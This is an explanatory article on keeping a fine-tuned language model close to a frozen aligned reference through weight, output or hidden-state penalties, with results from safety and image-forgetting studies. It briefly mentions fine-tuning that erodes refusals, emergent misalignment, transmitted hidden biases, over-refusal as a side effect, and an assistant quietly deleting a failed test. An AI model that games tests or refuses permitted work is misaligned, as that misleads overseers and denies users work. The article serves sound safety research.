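# Matching hidden states to a frozen aligned model during continued training

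## What can be held fixed when an aligned model is trained further?

Alignment training teaches a language model to answer helpfully and to decline to assist with serious harm. It is rarely the last stage of development. Companies and researchers then fine-tune the aligned model, training it further on a smaller dataset so that it writes better code or knows a hospital's procedures. Fine-tuning alters the network that alignment training shaped, so it can also change behaviour that the new data don't cover.

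In a typical case from *Guardrails in Logit Space* (Bach and Tran, 2026), one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of more than 50,000 everyday instructions with answers, raised the share of harmful responses from the chat model Llama-2-chat-7B from zero to between 23.7% and 31.7%, depending on the training settings. For the newer Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B, the share rose from 1.4% to about 14%. The damage varies considerably with the data. In *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025), a safety-trained Llama-2-7B gave unsafe answers to 66% of harmful prompts after training on 5,000 examples of school maths, but to only 6.2% after training on the same number of film-review classification examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier studies in which just 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. Flawed examples can also cause emergent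 misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad answers produces broadly harmful behaviour.

When a neural network learns one task after another, it tends to lose its ability on the earlier task quickly and drastically. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) traces the first demonstrations to 1989 and 1990. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) explains that forgetting happens because training on the new task changes weights that mattered for the old one.

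With alignment, though, further training puts a disposition at risk, which is harder to specify than a task. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, including untested ones. For example, a coding assistant might report a failed test instead of quietly deleting it. If it does so out of honesty, it will also admit that it cannot find a clause in a contract, and tell a user who writes in Faroese that it does not know the right dose. A list of prompts can cover only some of the situations where that tendency applies.

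A crude way to preserve alignment during further training is to mix in the old alignment data, but whoever does the fine-tuning may not have those data. The alternative is to keep a frozen copy of the aligned model, called the reference model, and penalise the model being trained for moving away from it. What this preserves depends on how the difference between the two models is measured.

### The chain from input to output

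A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms the vectors, and the last one yields a probability for every possible next token. The vectors in between are the hidden states. For an input $x$ the chain runs

$$x \;\to\; h_1(x) \;\to\; h_2(x) \;\to\; \dots \;\to\; h_L(x) \;\to\; p(\cdot \mid x).$$

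In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Most methods for language models take their hidden states from it.

The last step in the chain applies a matrix called the unembedding to the final hidden state $h_L$. The matrix holds one vector $w_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary, and the token's score, or logit, is the dot product $h_L^\top w_t$. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety Anchor* that a model refuses a request when its final hidden state gives a higher score to tokens such as "I cannot" than to tokens that would begin a compliant answer.

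Most of the experiments on fine-tuning do not retrain every parameter. They use low-rank adapters, or LoRA, the method of *LoRA* (2021). It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small correction beside it:

$$W = W_0 + \rho\, B A,$$

where $A$ has only $r$ rows, $B$ has only $r$ columns, and $\rho$ is a fixed scale. The number $r$ is the rank. For a square matrix of width 4,096 and rank 16, the adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million. There is a practical bonus. Switching the adapter off gives back the reference model, so a second copy need not sit in memory, as Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, point out.

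### Three ways to measure the distance

Write $\theta$ for the parameters of the model in training and $\theta_0$ for those of the reference model. The methods all minimise a sum of the same form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D(\theta, \theta_0).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the new data. $D$ is some distance to the reference model, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly that distance is penalized. At $\lambda = 0$, this is plain fine-tuning. If $\lambda$ is very large, the model barely changes and so learns almost nothing from the new data.

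The most literal choice of $D$ compares the parameters themselves. This is weight anchoring:

$$D_{\text{weight}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert_2^2 .$$

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, named it L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". Their complaint was against ordinary weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and so, in fine-tuning, away from everything the earlier training had found. L2-SP treats all parameters as equally important. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does not:

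$$D_{\text{EWC}} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2 .$$

The weight $F_i$, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, estimates how sharply the old model's predictions change when parameter $i$ changes slightly. Moving a parameter with a large $F_i$ therefore adds a larger penalty than moving any of the others by the same amount.

Weight anchoring needs no inputs during training, although EWC needs some old data beforehand to estimate $F_i$. Its penalty applies to the whole network, not just to behaviour on a chosen list of prompts, which is a great advantage in principle. But distance between parameters is a poor guide to difference in behaviour. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) followed networks from several random starting points and found that their parameters kept moving further apart while the functions they computed developed similarly.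 A small change in parameters can also change behaviour a lot. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on harmful examples under a tight limit on parameter distance, its answers grew steadily more harmful while the distance hardly changed.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies how hidden biases, such as a fondness for cats, pass from one model to another through training data with no visible trace of them. Large adapters of rank 256 picked up the bias less readily than small ones of rank 8. Adding a penalty that shrinks the adapter, and so pulls the model back towards its starting point, made the large adapters acquire the bias about as strongly as the small ones, or more so. Although the experiment tests gaining a trait rather than losing one, its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that keeping a model close to its old weights preserves its character.

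Output anchoring goes to the other end of the chain and compares predictions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions $p$ and $q$ over next tokens is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)} .$$

It is zero when the two agree and grows as $q$ gives less probability to tokens that $p$ favours. Suppose that the reference model begins a refusal with probability 0.9 and a compliant answer with probability 0.1, and that fine-tuning shifts these to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is then about 0.23. Swapping the roles of the two models gives 0.31, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. The penalty averages the divergence over a finite collection of inputs $\mathcal{A}$, the anchor set:

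$$D_{\text{output}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{A}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x) \,\Vert\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

*Learning without Forgetting* (2016) recorded an image classifier's label probabilities on each new image before further training, then trained the classifier to keep them while it learned the new labels. A competing method from the same period, less-forgetting learning, held the hidden representation steady instead. Current methods for preserving outputs are often more selective. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), limiting the KL penalty to safety-related tokens protected a model from harmful prompts better than a penalty on the full vocabulary.

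Output anchoring lets the parameters and hidden states change in any way that preserves the predictions on the anchor set. It does not directly constrain the model on other inputs.

Feature matching compares the vectors in the middle:

$$D_{\text{hidden}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{A}} \sum_{\ell \in S} \big\lVert h_\ell(x;\theta) - h_\ell(x;\theta_0) \big\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $S$ is the set of layers under comparison. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, built the penalty LDIFS ("L2 distance in feature space") on this formula. They worked with image models, and their argument starts from the weakness of L2-SP: parameters can lie far apart and still produce similar outputs, whereas the internal representation is where a network encodes its patterns. They offered this as a conjecture,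 to be tested. The formula itself leaves open the parameters, insofar as different parameters can produce the same hidden states, as well as any layer outside $S$ and any input outside $\mathcal{A}$.

### Why the middle of the chain might be the right place

Two models with identical parameters have identical hidden states on every input, and therefore identical outputs. But models with different parameters can have the same hidden states, and models with different hidden states can produce the same outputs. Matching hidden states is therefore a stricter requirement than matching outputs and a looser one than matching parameters. This ordering holds only for exact matches. In practice, a penalty produces an approximate match, and a small distance at one level can accompany a large distance at another, as the experiments on weight anchoring show.

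The choice of which hidden states to compare also matters. If the unembedding stays frozen and the vector entering it matches, the predictions match too. The reverse is very nearly true. Llama-3.1-8B computes scores for about 128,000 tokens from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so matching all the scores generally forces the final hidden state to match. At that layer, the two penalties are therefore zero at the same solution, but they weight errors differently. Squared distance weights every direction in the vector equally, while KL divergence gives the most weight to shifts that affect likely tokens. Feature matching adds further constraints only at earlier layers, where different internal computations can still lead to the same predictions.

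Matching hidden states on coding prompts could protect a model's honesty about contracts if the model uses the same internal computations to be honest about a failed test and about a missing clause. A penalty on coding answers alone might not do this. Whether those computations are shared is an empirical question.

Like output anchoring, feature matching has the weakness of needing an anchor set. *Learning without Forgetting* uses the new training images as anchors and acknowledges that they may sample the old domain poorly. Kaczér and colleagues also compute their penalties on the fine-tuning data. Other researchers store old prompts or have the frozen model write the anchors. van de Ven and colleagues regard the best choice as largely an open question, and it can matter a great deal. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026)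 taught a language model 100 batches of facts in sequence. Two of their penalties matched the previous model's predictions, one on the current batch and the other on text that the previous model had generated in the style of earlier batches. The generated text and a way of merging each adapter into the weights before the next batch were the two ingredients with the largest average benefit. Recalling facts is very different from keeping a disposition, but the choice of inputs probably matters for both.

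This makes published comparisons hard to interpret. Alssum and colleagues tested all three levels in one set-up, fine-tuning their safety-trained Llama-2-7B on harmless maths or code. Below, "unsafe" is the percentage of harmful prompts that the model answered unsafely, and "score" is the percentage of new-task problems it solved.

| Held near the reference | Compared on | Maths: unsafe | Maths: score | Code: unsafe | Code: score |
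|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| Parameters (EWC) | no inputs | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Last hidden state | the new task's data | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| Logits | stored harmful prompts | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |

EWC does badly here. It preserves little safety in the maths training, and in the code training it cuts what the model learns by more than half. Of the other two methods, logit matching appears to do better, but it used stored harmful prompts, and the safety test also consists of harmful prompts. The hidden-state penalty (which Alssum and colleagues confusingly label "Learning without Forgetting") used only maths problems or code. The table therefore doesn't show whether the apparent advantage of logit matching comes from matching logits or from using harmful prompts.

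Refusals of prompts that merely sound dangerous complicate the ranking. When 10% of the maths data was harmful, the model with logit matching refused 14.4% of these prompts, against 3.0% for the hidden-state version. Some of its low rate of unsafe answers may therefore be due to over-caution, which is also a change in disposition. The hidden-state figures for maths and for film reviews are identical to the decimal for clean data and for data with 10% harmful examples, which looks like a copying error in one of the tables. With 20% harmful examples in the maths data, the share of unsafe answers under the hidden-state penalty jumped to 55.6%.

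The score columns matter as much as the safety columns because every penalty reduces plasticity, the model's remaining ability to learn new tasks, to some extent. Any of the penalties can preserve the old behaviour perfectly if $\lambda$ is large enough to stop learning altogether. A fair comparison must therefore hold the anchor set and the new-task score fixed, and test inputs that the anchor set does not cover. Feature matching is worth using instead of output anchoring only if it preserves the model's dispositions better in that comparison.

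## How does matching features reduce forgetting?

Feature matching comes from research on image classifiers, where forgetting is easy to produce and measure. In one early test, a small network correctly classified 99.3% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard set of grey scans, but only 31.0% of the digits in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Fine-tuning on the photographs raised SVHN accuracy to 87.8% but lowered MNIST accuracy to 59.9%, even though the task was still to name the same ten digits.

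Jung, Ju and colleagues proposed a remedy for this case in *Less-forgetting Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2016) and reported fuller comparisons in *Less-forgetful Learning for Domain Expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2017, published at AAAI in 2018). They wanted a single network that handles both kinds of picture when the kind isn't specified in advance, and they assumed that the old training images were no longer available.

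### A frozen classifier and a penalty on its input

Their method treats the network as two parts. All the layers up to the last hidden one extract features. The final layer is a linear classifier, which gives each class $c$ a score $w_c^\top h_L + b_c$ and picks the class with the highest score. The boundary between two classes, say 3 and 8, consists of the feature vectors for which their scores are equal. Jung and colleagues ask for two properties:

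1. The decision boundaries do not change.
2. On old images, the features that the new network extracts stay close to those that the old network extracted.

It is easy to see why the two together prevent forgetting. Suppose that the features of an old image shift by a vector $\delta$ while the classifier stays fixed. The gap between the scores for 3 and 8 then changes by

$$\big\lvert (w_3 - w_8)^\top \delta \big\rvert \;\le\; \lVert w_3 - w_8 \rVert\, \lVert \delta \rVert .$$

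An image that the old network classified by a comfortable margin therefore keeps its label as long as the shift is small.

To keep the boundaries in place, Jung and colleagues simply freeze the classifier's weights. They cannot enforce closeness on the old images, which they don't have, so they enforce it on the new ones and hope that it carries over. The procedure starts with two copies of the old network. One stays untouched as the reference. The other trains on the new images alone, with its classifier frozen, to minimise

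$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\big\lVert h_L(x;\theta) - h_L(x;\theta_0) \big\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for getting the new labels right, and $h_L$ is the layer just below the classifier. In this network it has 200 numbers. After training on SVHN, accuracy in per cent was as follows:

| Method | MNIST (old) | SVHN (new) |
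|---|---|---|
| No further training | 99.3 | 31.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 59.9 | 87.8 |
| Fine-tuning the classifier only | 67.4 | 52.0 |
| Weight anchoring | 80.3 | 86.6 |
| EWC | 94.2 | 79.3 |
| Output matching | 94.8 | 83.8 |
| Less-forgetting, $\lambda$ = 0.0016 | 97.4 | 83.8 |
| Less-forgetting, $\lambda$ = 0.00039 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Less-forgetting, $\lambda$ = 0.0002 | 85.3 | 88.6 |

Preserving hidden states does not preserve behaviour if the layers that use them change, which is why freezing the classifier matters. In the run that trained only the classifier, the features stayed the same on every image, but the network still lost 32 points on MNIST because the classifier's decision boundaries moved.

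In the 2016 paper, Jung and colleagues note that a fixed boundary makes new data harder to learn, and in a variant for ordinary training they unfreeze it at intervals. Freezing the boundary also suits only cases like this one, where old and new images share the same classes.

The output-matching row, an adapted version of *Learning without Forgetting*, allows an unusually clean comparison because both penalties used the same SVHN images. At $\lambda$ = 0.0016, feature matching reached the same score on the new data as output matching while keeping 97.4% on the old data, against 94.8% for output matching. But a ten-class classifier favours feature matching more than a language model does. The classifier's ten scores leave at least 190 of the 200 feature directions unconstrained, so matching the features demands more than matching the outputs, whereas a language model's scores almost completely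 determine its final hidden state.

Smaller shifts in the data gave smaller gains. Jung and colleagues also trained a classifier on colour photographs and fine-tuned it on grey ones. Less-forgetting learning with a moderate $\lambda$ reached 74.8% accuracy on colour and 74.6% on grey, compared with 69.4% and 70.8% for plain fine-tuning. When the new photographs were unusually dark or bright, it kept 85.0% accuracy on normal ones, compared with 80.1% for plain fine-tuning, but was 1.3 points less accurate on the new ones.

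The later version of *Learning without Forgetting*, whose own method is output matching, compares that method with less-forgetting learning on seven pairs of tasks. In each pair, the new task brings new labels, such as bird species, and so needs new output weights. Less-forgetting learning scored lower on the new task in all seven pairs. On the old task, it scored lower in four, higher in two and the same in one. The paper suggests that output matching learned the new tasks better because it leaves the shared features freer to change. Most of these gaps are under two points, and a different $\lambda$ would shift some of them, but they cast doubt on any general advantage from holding the last layer.

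### LDIFS: matching several layers

Mukhoti and colleagues returned to the idea with much larger models, mainly CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder. Its developers trained both on 400 million captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption end up with similar vectors. A model like this has no single old task on which to measure forgetting, and its training data are often unavailable.

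They therefore used linear probes. To probe a network, a researcher freezes it, runs labelled images through it and fits a linear classifier to the features that come out. The accuracy of that classifier on test images, $A_{\text{LP}}$, shows how well the features separate the classes. Forgetting is the change in this accuracy on some dataset $\mathcal{D}$ that played no part in the fine-tuning:

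$$\Delta_{\text{LP}}(\mathcal{D}) = A_{\text{LP}}(\theta, \mathcal{D}) - A_{\text{LP}}(\theta_0, \mathcal{D}).$$

A negative value means that the model has lost something.

LDIFS collects hidden states at five points in the image encoder. At each point, CLIP's encoder produces 50 vectors of 768 numbers, which LDIFS joins into one vector and scales to length one. It then concatenates the five results and penalises the squared distance to the same vector computed from the reference model, averaged over the fine-tuning images. This is the feature-matching formula $D_{\text{hidden}}$ with $h_\ell / \lVert h_\ell\rVert$ in place of each $h_\ell$.

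The squared distance between two vectors of length one is $2 - 2\cos\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between them. The penalty therefore measures changes in direction but not in length, which prevents a layer with large values from dominating the others. Mukhoti and colleagues chose $\lambda = 10$ because it gave the best validation accuracy on the new tasks, so the choice required no data about what the model might forget.

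They fine-tuned CLIP separately on ten image datasets, including car models, textures, satellite pictures and traffic signs, and probed each model on the others. Fine-tuning on SVHN reduced probe accuracy the most. The table gives the average change in probe accuracy on eight other datasets. The last column gives the average without the traffic signs, calculated from the same per-dataset results.

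| Fine-tuned on SVHN with | SVHN accuracy (%) | Average probe change | Without traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 97.5 | −8.73 | −10.7 |
| L2-SP | 96.5 | −2.11 | −3.3 |
| LDIFS | 97.0 | −0.29 | −1.2 |

All three runs began with a classifier taken from a linear probe. Starting from one built from CLIP's text vectors made unpenalised training even worse, at −11.12. Probe accuracy on traffic signs rose by 5 to 6 points under every method, probably because many signs carry numbers, so the signs have their own column. The average for LDIFS is near zero partly because this gain offsets losses of 2.9 points on cars and 2.7 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LDIFS still leads the other two methods when the signs are excluded.

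The SVHN results also somewhat overstate LDIFS's advantage over weight anchoring. Averaged over all ten fine-tuning tasks, the probe change was −2.6 without a penalty, +0.3 with L2-SP and +0.9 with LDIFS. LDIFS was the best method tested in eight of the ten, and it learned the new tasks about a point better than L2-SP, but L2-SP already caused little forgetting on most datasets. LDIFS also reduced forgetting in other vision models fine-tuned on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. With LDIFS, a CLIP model of an older design lost 0.1 points instead of 3.4, and a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, lost 0.9 instead of 4.4.

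Mukhoti and colleagues also applied LDIFS to the last layer alone while fine-tuning on EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset. Probe accuracy on other datasets was clearly lower than with all five layers, and the full set of hidden states drifted away from the reference model. In another experiment, they fine-tuned CLIP on three datasets in a row, in three different sequences, and probed it on six datasets outside the sequence. Without a penalty, average accuracy on those six fell by 4.0 to 4.5 points. With less-forgetting learning, which constrains only the last layer, it fell by 3.6 to 3.8 points. With LDIFS, it changed by at most 0.23 points in either direction.

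This is a little surprising, because a linear probe uses only the final features. If those matched the reference model's on every image, the probe would score the same regardless of the earlier layers. So when only the last layer was matched, the final features must have differed from the reference model's on images that the penalty did not cover. A network can produce the right final features for satellite images in many ways, and constraining the earlier layers rules out some of the ways that would ruin its features for cars. Matching five layers also adds up to a heavier penalty than matching one at the same $\lambda$, which may explain part of the difference.

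### Does the match extend to other images?

LDIFS is computed only on the fine-tuning images, which in the EuroSAT experiment were 19,600 satellite pictures in ten categories. Mukhoti and colleagues found that the model's features also stayed close to the reference on small photographs of animals and vehicles and on German traffic signs, closer than with any other method they tried, even though its parameters moved further than under L2-SP. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that samples from the fine-tuning set can be enough to preserve the model's behaviour on other data.

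This is the most encouraging result in the vision literature for preserving a disposition such as honesty. If matching hidden states on one narrow set of inputs also keeps them stable on other inputs, the anchor set doesn't have to cover every situation in which a model should be honest.

Each picture contributes 192,000 numbers to the LDIFS comparison, so an exact match on the EuroSAT training set would impose about 3.8 billion conditions on an encoder with roughly 88 million parameters. Matching ten class scores per picture would impose only 196,000. Many of the feature conditions are redundant because satellite pictures resemble one another, and a penalty satisfies none of them exactly. Still, they make it much harder for the encoder to work well on satellite pictures while failing on everything else, which helps explain why matching features reduces forgetting.

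MNIST was probably the hardest test, because its grey handwritten digits are unlike almost anything in the other datasets. Fine-tuning on MNIST without a penalty cut probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 16.7 points. With LDIFS, which matched features only on digit images, CIFAR-100 accuracy rose by 0.5 points.

Replaying old training data preserved accuracy on the datasets it covered, but not on others. In the three-dataset sequences, Mukhoti and colleagues also retrained CLIP on all the data so far each time a new dataset arrived. In most cases, this preserved accuracy on the datasets in the sequence slightly better than LDIFS did, but probe accuracy on the six datasets outside the sequence fell by 4.7 to 5.0 points.

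By contrast, matching features did not reduce forgetting in an older experiment with MNIST. *Learning without Forgetting* starts from AlexNet, an early image network that classified 57.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and trains it to read MNIST digits as well. Plain fine-tuning reduced ImageNet accuracy to 47.0%, and less-forgetting learning, which matches features on the digits, reduced it to 46.9%. That experiment matched one layer instead of five, and it measured accuracy through the network's old classifier instead of a new probe. Either difference could explain the result.

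Other researchers use a broader anchor set. *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduces ZSCL, which matches CLIP to its original version on a separate collection of varied images. The images need no labels and don't have to come from CLIP's training data. *Select and Distill* (2024) builds on the same idea but notes that the method may fail to protect an earlier fine-tuning task, such as one on medical images, if the collection differs greatly from it. A varied collection also doesn't guarantee better results. In Mukhoti and colleagues' task sequences, ZSCL lost about 3 points on the outside datasets, more than LDIFS lost with no extra images.

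### What a linear probe cannot show

Most of the evidence for LDIFS comes from linear probes, whose accuracy can stay high even when the network's own accuracy falls. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example. If the features entering a classifier are shuffled, the network's accuracy collapses because each weight now multiplies the wrong number, but a new probe fitted to the shuffled features does as well as before. In real training sequences the gap was milder, though a network's own accuracy on old tasks still fell much further than probe accuracy did. When measured with probes, plain fine-tuning sometimes rivalled methods designed to prevent forgetting.

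The LDIFS results show the same gap. CLIP can classify pictures without a probe. Its text encoder turns each class name into a vector, and CLIP assigns the picture to the class whose vector fits best. This is called zero-shot classification. After fine-tuning on SVHN with LDIFS, CLIP's accuracy on EuroSAT fell by 0.8 points when measured with a probe and by 13.7 points in zero-shot classification. After fine-tuning on MNIST, probe accuracy did not change, but zero-shot accuracy fell by 12.6 points. The features still contained the information needed to tell a forest from a motorway, but CLIP had become much worse at using it without a probe.

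Mukhoti and colleagues prefer the probe because fine-tuning can change the image encoder's features so that they no longer correspond to the text encoder's, without destroying the knowledge they contain. The probe is a sensible measure of knowledge, but a disposition depends on how the model uses that knowledge. A language model could lose its disposition to refuse and answer a question about poisoning someone, yet still represent the question's subject clearly enough for a perfect probe score.

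*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) explicitly separates knowledge that a network still stores from knowledge that it can still use. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) finds that a simple linear realignment of the features restores a substantial part of the concept information that seemed lost after further training. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) studies making a classifier forget a class on purpose, and warns that a probe may still recover the class after the outputs have stopped showing it. Even small losses in what a probe can recover can matter, though. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) cites a study by Hess and colleagues in which seemingly mild forgetting in the features harmed a network's ability to build up good representations over time.

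None of this is evidence against feature matching, which constrains the features more tightly than a probe can detect. Shuffling or rotating the features would leave probe accuracy unchanged but incur a large matching penalty. The early digit experiment is better evidence about behaviour than the later work on CLIP because it measured accuracy through the network's own frozen classifier. When Kaczér and colleagues later tried LDIFS on language models, they could test the models' answers directly.

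### Matching neighbours instead of points

The choice of measure also affects the most direct challenge to LDIFS, *Proxy-FDA* (Huang, Seto and colleagues, 2025). *Proxy-FDA* argues that tying every feature vector to its old position is too strict, and that a model's knowledge lies largely in which pictures it places near each other. For each picture in a training batch, the method finds its nearest neighbours in the reference model's features, then trains the new model to keep those neighbours close and the other pictures apart, weighting each pair by its original similarity. A small extra network generates artificial feature vectors, the "proxies", to add variety when the fine-tuning data are scarce.

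After fine-tuning on SVHN, the average probe change on other datasets was +0.92, against −0.29 for LDIFS. Over ten fine-tuning tasks it was +1.5 against +0.9. In the EuroSAT run, the model trained this way moved further from the reference in squared distance than the LDIFS model but forgot less, so the distance that LDIFS minimises is an imperfect guide to forgetting, at least as probes measure it. The benefit again extended to datasets the penalty was not applied to, which supports the idea that preserved features carry over. However, these results are not an independent check on LDIFS. The LDIFS figures in the main comparison match the original ones to the second decimal, so Huang and colleagues probably took them from the earlier paper.

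The looser penalty also might not preserve a disposition. It depends only on the angles between the new model's own feature vectors, so rotating all of them together would not increase it. A new linear probe would adapt to the rotation without any loss, but a frozen classifier, or any later layer that relies on the old directions, would not. How much a penalty can safely let the features change therefore depends on what has to keep working with them afterwards. PODNet, another method for image classifiers, loosens the match differently, by comparing pooled summaries of the features.

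## How much of the representation should be held?

Requiring an exact match penalises every change to a hidden state, including harmless changes and changes that new learning needs. *Continually Learning Self-Supervised Representations with Projected Functional Regularization* (Gomez-Villa, Twardowski and colleagues, 2021) points out that any new feature makes the hidden state differ from the old one, so the penalty directly discourages learning it. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker conditions. Each ignores some part of the old hidden state, and the risk for alignment is that a disposition could depend on that part.

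Most of this work concerns class-incremental learning, in which an image classifier learns new classes in steps and must distinguish all the classes so far after each step. The reference model is usually the network from the end of the previous step, so small shifts can add up. An aligned language model could instead serve as a fixed reference throughout. In the formulas below, $h$ and $h^0$ are the hidden states of the model in training and the reference model on the same input, and $\Delta = h - h^0$.

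### Direction without length

The mildest relaxation penalises changes in a vector's direction but not in its length. Hou and colleagues introduced it for class-incremental learning in 2019 with a method called LUCIR (some papers write UCIR). Their classifier kept 20 images of each old class but saw hundreds of each new one. According to *PODNet* (Douillard, Cord and colleagues, 2020), Hou and colleagues observed that the final layer's weights grew much larger for the new classes than for the old ones. *Lifelong Intent Detection via Multi-Strategy Rebalancing* (2021) reports that in a language task, sorting users' requests by purpose, the feature vectors of new classes also become much longer, which tilts the model's predictions towards those classes.

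LUCIR scales both the features and the class weights to length one, so that a class's score depends only on an angle. Its penalty on the last hidden state, which *Single image calibration using knowledge distillation approaches* (2022) later borrowed for a regression problem, is

$$D_{\text{cos}} = 1 - \frac{h^\top h^0}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h^0\rVert}.$$

Cosine distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. LDIFS makes essentially the same comparison at five layers.

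LUCIR can leave the vector's length unconstrained because its classifier ignores length. In a network whose last layer takes ordinary dot products, length controls confidence. Suppose the final hidden state gives a refusal a probability of 0.9 and a compliant answer 0.1. Halving the vector's length halves the gap between the two scores and moves the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, but the cosine penalty stays at zero. Llama models largely avoid this problem because they rescale the hidden state to a standard size before each layer and again before the unembedding. Length still affects how much each layer's update can change the direction of the hidden state, but it seems unlikely to encode a disposition in these models.

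### Sums over the image

PODNet also lets activations move around within a layer. A convolutional layer, the standard building block of older image networks, produces one grid of numbers per channel. Each channel responds to some visual pattern, and the grid records where in the picture the pattern occurs. Write $a_{c,r,k}$ for the activation of channel $c$ at row $r$ and column $k$, and $a^0_{c,r,k}$ for the reference model's. The exact penalty compares them one by one:

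$$D_{\text{pixel}} = \sum_c \sum_r \sum_k \big(a_{c,r,k} - a^0_{c,r,k}\big)^2 .$$

Moving one of the sums inside the square makes the penalty weaker. If the sum over columns goes inside, the penalty compares only the total of each row, and an activation can slide along its row at no cost:

$$D_{\text{width}} = \sum_c \sum_r \Big(\sum_k a_{c,r,k} - \sum_k a^0_{c,r,k}\Big)^2 .$$

Putting the sum over rows inside gives the corresponding penalty on column totals:

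$$D_{\text{height}} = \sum_c \sum_k \Big(\sum_r a_{c,r,k} - \sum_r a^0_{c,r,k}\Big)^2 .$$

PODNet adds them, $D_{\text{spatial}} = D_{\text{width}} + D_{\text{height}}$. For a channel with an 8-by-8 grid, this replaces 64 comparisons with 16.

A 2-by-2 grid shows what can still change:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two active cells have swapped columns. Every row and column still adds up to 1, so $D_{\text{spatial}}$ is zero, although all four numbers have changed and $D_{\text{pixel}}$ is 4. If only the upper activation had moved, the column totals would have changed from 1 and 1 to 0 and 2, and $D_{\text{spatial}}$ would be 2. The pooled penalty therefore allows rearrangements that preserve the row and column totals but discourages a general shift to one side of the picture.

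In practice, Douillard and colleagues square each activation before summing and then scale the totals to length one. Squaring discards the sign, so an activation that flips from +1 to −1 costs nothing either. A second term does register such a flip at the last hidden layer, where it compares the whole vector after scaling:

$$D_{\text{POD}} = \frac{\lambda_c}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} D_{\text{spatial}}^{(\ell)} + \lambda_f \left\lVert \frac{h_L}{\lVert h_L\rVert} - \frac{h_L^0}{\lVert h_L^0\rVert} \right\rVert_2^2 .$$

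At $\lambda_c = 0$ this reduces to LUCIR's constraint.

To choose the pooling, Douillard and colleagues trained a network on 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and then added the other 50 one at a time. The scores below are the percentage of test images from all classes seen so far that the network's own classifier labeled correctly, averaged over the steps.

| Compared at the earlier layers | With the last-layer term | Without it |
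|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.0 | 40.8 |
| Every activation | 52.3 | 40.8 |
| Sums over channels | 54.6 | 50.3 |
| Sum over the whole grid | 56.0 | 53.9 |
| Row totals | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Column totals | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Row and column totals | 58.0 | 57.6 |

Douillard and colleagues found that matching every activation in the earlier layers was no better than leaving those layers alone. Adding this matching to the last-layer term raised accuracy on the oldest classes by 5 points but lowered it on the newest by 2. Matching row and column totals instead raised accuracy on the oldest classes by 7 points and lowered it on the newest by only 0.2.

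The benefit of pooling grew with the number of steps. When the last 50 classes were added in five batches of ten, PODNet scored 64.8% and LUCIR 64.0%. When they were added one at a time, the scores were 58.0% and 49.3%. Some of that gap comes from PODNet's classifier, which represents each class by several vectors instead of one, but PODNet with LUCIR's kind of classifier still scored 55.7%.

LDIFS also matches individual activations at several layers, yet it worked well for Mukhoti and colleagues. They started from CLIP, whose features already suited most new tasks before fine-tuning, whereas PODNet's network had been trained on only 50 classes of small photographs and still had to learn much of what it needed. An aligned language model is more like CLIP in this respect.

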